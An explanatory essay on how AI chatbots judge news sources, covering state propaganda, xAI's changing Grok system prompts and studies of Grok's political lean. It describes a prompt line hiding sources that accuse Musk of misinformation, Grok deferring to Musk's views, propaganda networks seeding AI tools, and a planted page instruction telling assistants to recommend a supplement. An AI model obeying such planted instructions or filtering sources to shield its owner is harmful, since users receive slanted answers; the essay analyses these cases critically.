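A reader can learn more from an outlet's name than from an author's nationality, because editors control what the outlet publishes and its past articles show what they tend to choose. Chinese people have no common editor, so knowing that an author is Chinese gives a reader no comparable record to go on.

Suppose checks of old articles show that two newspapers each praise 80% of the supplements that work, but the first also praises 10% of the useless ones and the second praises 50% of them. If a reader starts with a 0.5 probability that the knee capsules work, praise from the first newspaper should raise it to 0.89 and praise from the second to 0.62, a 27-point gap that their records justify.

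Judging a newspaper by its name becomes prejudice when the reader extends that judgment further than the newspaper's record justifies. A newspaper that is careless about supplements may be excellent on local courts, and it may have replaced its health editor since the checks. The name should also matter less as the reader learns more about the article. If both newspapers link to the same trial report and the assistant has read it, finding the link in the careless newspaper is no longer a reason to doubt what the report contains.

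State propaganda outlets are a hard case because their records justify strong distrust on some subjects and very little on others. Suppose an army is accused of shelling a hospital, and the government's broadcaster would deny it 95% of the time if the accusation were true and 99% of the time if it were false. A denial should lower a reader's belief in the shelling only from 0.50 to 0.49, while an admission should raise it from 0.50 to 0.83, because the broadcaster would so rarely make one. The same broadcaster may be perfectly reliable on football scores, and it is a good source on what the government wants people to think.

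This suggests discounting a state outlet heavily where its government has a stake, without treating its statements as false. It can be hard to decide where that stake ends. A government may care about football coverage if it is hosting the tournament, and a report on a foreign hospital may be meant to make hospitals at home look better. A reader who can't tell whether the government has a stake has good reason to look for another source.

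It is also easy to put the wrong outlets in this class. Public money doesn't give a government control over what journalists publish, as the BBC's reporting on British governments shows. Knowing that an outlet repeatedly publishes stories its government dislikes is more useful than knowing who pays for it. Discounting everyone from the country would repeat DeepSeek's mistake.

If a model trusts a source less because of its name, a propagandist can publish under other names. Germani and Spitale cite a 2025 report by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which said that Russian propaganda from a Moscow-based network had reached Western AI tools. They think people probably overstate the effect of such campaigns on models. But if repetition can sway a model, a network of unfamiliar websites could exploit that, and a rule about one state broadcaster wouldn't prevent it.

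### xAI's instructions for Grok

A developer can write a judgement about sources directly into a system prompt. In February 2025, users who read the published prompt for xAI's chatbot Grok found an instruction to ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said an employee had added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that Musk wasn't involved. The company removed the line after people pointed it out, and Babuschkin took this as proof that publishing the prompts worked.

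VentureBeat's *xAI’s new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* describes complaints that the line protected the reputations of Musk and his political ally. The line also selected sources by their conclusions, which would be a flaw whoever wrote it. Grok must ignore every source that says Musk has spread misinformation, whether that is one of the ten best sources or eight of them. In either case, none of the remaining sources makes the accusation, so reading them can't help Grok find out whether it is true.

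Later instructions were less crude. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that by May 2025 the prompt warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authorities or media. In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" over its answer that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* notes that several studies support that answer. PolitiFact reports that by early July Musk had been promising for weeks to overhaul Grok.

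On 6 July, xAI added the line "Assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" to Grok's instructions. According to *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*, the fuller text told Grok to look for diverse sources representing all parties when a question involved current events, subjective claims or statistics, and said it need not repeat the assumption about the media. In the published version, another new line told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as long as they were well substantiated.

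The media rule is defensible. It covers viewpoints, not every fact a newspaper reports, and a columnist's opinion usually leans one way. It also comes with a request for sources from all sides, which could help a model that trusts institutions too much or misses a bias that most newspapers share. A model can also assume a source is biased without dismissing what the source says.

But the rule has the model assume a bias before looking at the source, which is closer to cynicism than to suspicion. It also doesn't specify the direction or size of the bias, so Grok would have to get the direction from somewhere else, perhaps its training or the neighbouring line about politically incorrect claims. The limit to "subjective viewpoints" is also weaker than it looks, since Musk's complaint in June was about an empirical claim. If a model can call an unwelcome finding a viewpoint, the rule applies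 to nearly anything.

xAI's choice of target also raises a question about its own interests. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Musk has called his social network X "the best source of news" and told its users that they "are the media now". An instruction that singles out the media for distrust helps a competitor of the media. That doesn't make the instruction wrong, but it is a reason to want evidence that it improves Grok's accuracy. An unofficial copy of the prompt, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), answers part of the objection by extending the assumption of bias to X users. Users who never see the instruction can't make allowances for it in Grok's answers.

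xAI changed Grok's instructions several times that month. On 11 July, The Decoder reports, it added an instruction not to blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media. xAI also found that when users asked Grok 4 what it thought, it sometimes searched for what Musk or the company had said. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2025), xAI responded on 15 July by requiring Grok to base its answers on its "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. This was probably an improvement, since Grok wasn't being independent if it distrusted newspapers but looked to its owner for opinions.

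A second change that day dealt with questions about Grok itself. When asked for its surname, Grok had searched the web and picked up a viral joke in which it called itself "MechaHitler". The new instruction was that third-party sources "cannot be trusted" about Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences. Ignoring the web makes sense for a question about Grok's surname but not for one about its behaviour, because outside reporters may know about failures that the model has no record of. Like the February line, this instruction protects its subject from the people best placed to criticise it.

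It is unclear what Grok's instructions say now. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk’s views* describes a July 2025 prompt with a request for sources representing all parties and a warning that subjective media sources could be biased. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* still credited xAI with regularly publishing its full prompts. But Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major lab to publish its chat products' system prompts.

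Even in 2025, published prompts were not always a reliable record of the instructions a model received. After Grok posted antisemitic messages that July, xAI blamed a prompt containing a sentence that, as Willison points out, had never appeared in the published versions.

### What changed Grok's answers

The *New York Times* tested the prompts by putting them back into Grok through its API, the interface that programmers use, and asking 41 political questions. By 11 July, the changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. But about a third of the answers, mostly on social issues, moved to the left, according to a finding quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). A version of Grok for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave more neutral answers.

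The reporters changed the prompt themselves, so the comparison is good evidence that prompts altered Grok's answers. But xAI changed other lines too, so the comparison can't show how much the line about the media contributed. Grok could have given a politically incorrect answer because it was instructed to, even if it trusted newspapers as much as before. Testing the media line would require two prompts that differ only in that line, and questions with known answers.

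Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) describes a study by Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University in which Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of nearly 500 election races, drawing partly on conservative sources. Without web access, it refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases. The researchers also noticed that some of Grok's requests contained extra instructions that users couldn't see. Grok's recommendations therefore seem to depend heavily on the search, but the Republican lean could come from the search engine, the hidden instructions or Grok's judgement of the pages.

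*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, July 2026) shows how hard it is to separate such causes from outside. The study began when Grok cited Frank Salter, a writer whose ethnonationalist ideas mainstream biologists reject, as a valid reference. The researchers then asked versions of Claude, Grok, GPT and Gemini to rate a statement of those ideas from 0 (completely unreliable) to 100 (fully supported by scientific consensus). The statement starts from accepted ideas about kinship and ends by claiming that migration creates evolutionary pressure to keep populations distinct. The prompt didn't mention Salter, so the models rated the claim, not its source.

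In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast rated the fringe claim 74.8 on average through the API, while Grok 4 gave it 24.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it 15. All the models did well on two control statements, rating a basic account of natural selection at 95 or more and a discredited theory of inheritance at 5 or less. Ratings of the fringe claim also varied with the date and with how the researchers accessed the model.

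| Model and date | Through the API | On the website |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, late October 2025 | 24.8 | 33.2 (from 10 to 92) |
| Grok 4, 8–11 November 2025 | 24.8 | 71.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, late November 2025 | 74.8 | 71.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, February 2026 | 75.0 | 5.5 (13 of 15 answers were 0) |
| Gemini 3 Pro, February 2026 | 15.0 | 35.7 |

Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the claim in all 15 attempts on the website, but gave it 25 every time through the API.

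The jump on Grok's website in early November is the most suggestive result. On 7 November, Musk shared a post that cited sources inside xAI about a change to the system prompt, and the API scores stayed the same. But the researchers never saw the prompt. A website can differ from an API in its safety filters, settings and the model that answers, and xAI could have changed any of these at the same time. Grok 4 Fast scored 70 through the API later that month, almost the same as "Grok 4" on the website, so the site may have switched to the faster model.

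Scarso and colleagues acknowledge that they had no access to the internal records that could explain the changes. They also tested only one fringe claim and required a single-number answer, so a different claim might produce a different ranking of the models. To isolate the effect of a prompt, someone would have to run one fixed model with and without it and keep every other setting the same. The test would also have to include surprising claims that are true, because in Pradhan and Goley's experiment, instructions to check statistics sometimes lowered trust in valid statistics too.

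### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish general principles for how their models should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution says Claude should treat instructions inside documents, search results and tool outputs as information, not as orders. If the capsule maker's page contains a hidden line telling AI assistants to recommend the capsules, Claude should notice the line but not obey it. OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised during 2025, similarly classes quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as untrusted by default, so instructions in them have no authority.

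A model can refuse a page's instructions and still believe its facts. A page with a hidden instruction may still list the right ingredients, though the attempt to manipulate its readers is a good reason to check them. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should use judgement about what to believe. It can reasonably trust an established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that the tool is faulty, but should be more sceptical of low-quality websites. The Model Spec says models should fairly describe the significant views on a disputed question, particularly those that reliable sources support, without giving weak views equal space.

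Both companies also ask for some good faith, mainly towards the people a model is talking to. The Model Spec tells models to assume users have good intentions, and the constitution lists assuming bad intent on thin evidence as a fault of overcautious assistants. The constitution also asks Claude to extend reasonable good faith to other AI agents it works with, while staying on guard and taking their conduct into account. These requests don't directly cover the author of an anonymous web page, who is neither a user nor a colleague.

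Unlike xAI's line, these principles don't assume that a whole profession is biased, so a model following them can treat a careful newspaper differently from a careless one. But the model still has to decide which sources are reliable, and it will probably rely on what it learned in training, including mistakes like Qwen's ranking of the *Daily Mail*. Outsiders can't read a preference learned in training the way they could read xAI's sentence about the media and dispute it within days.
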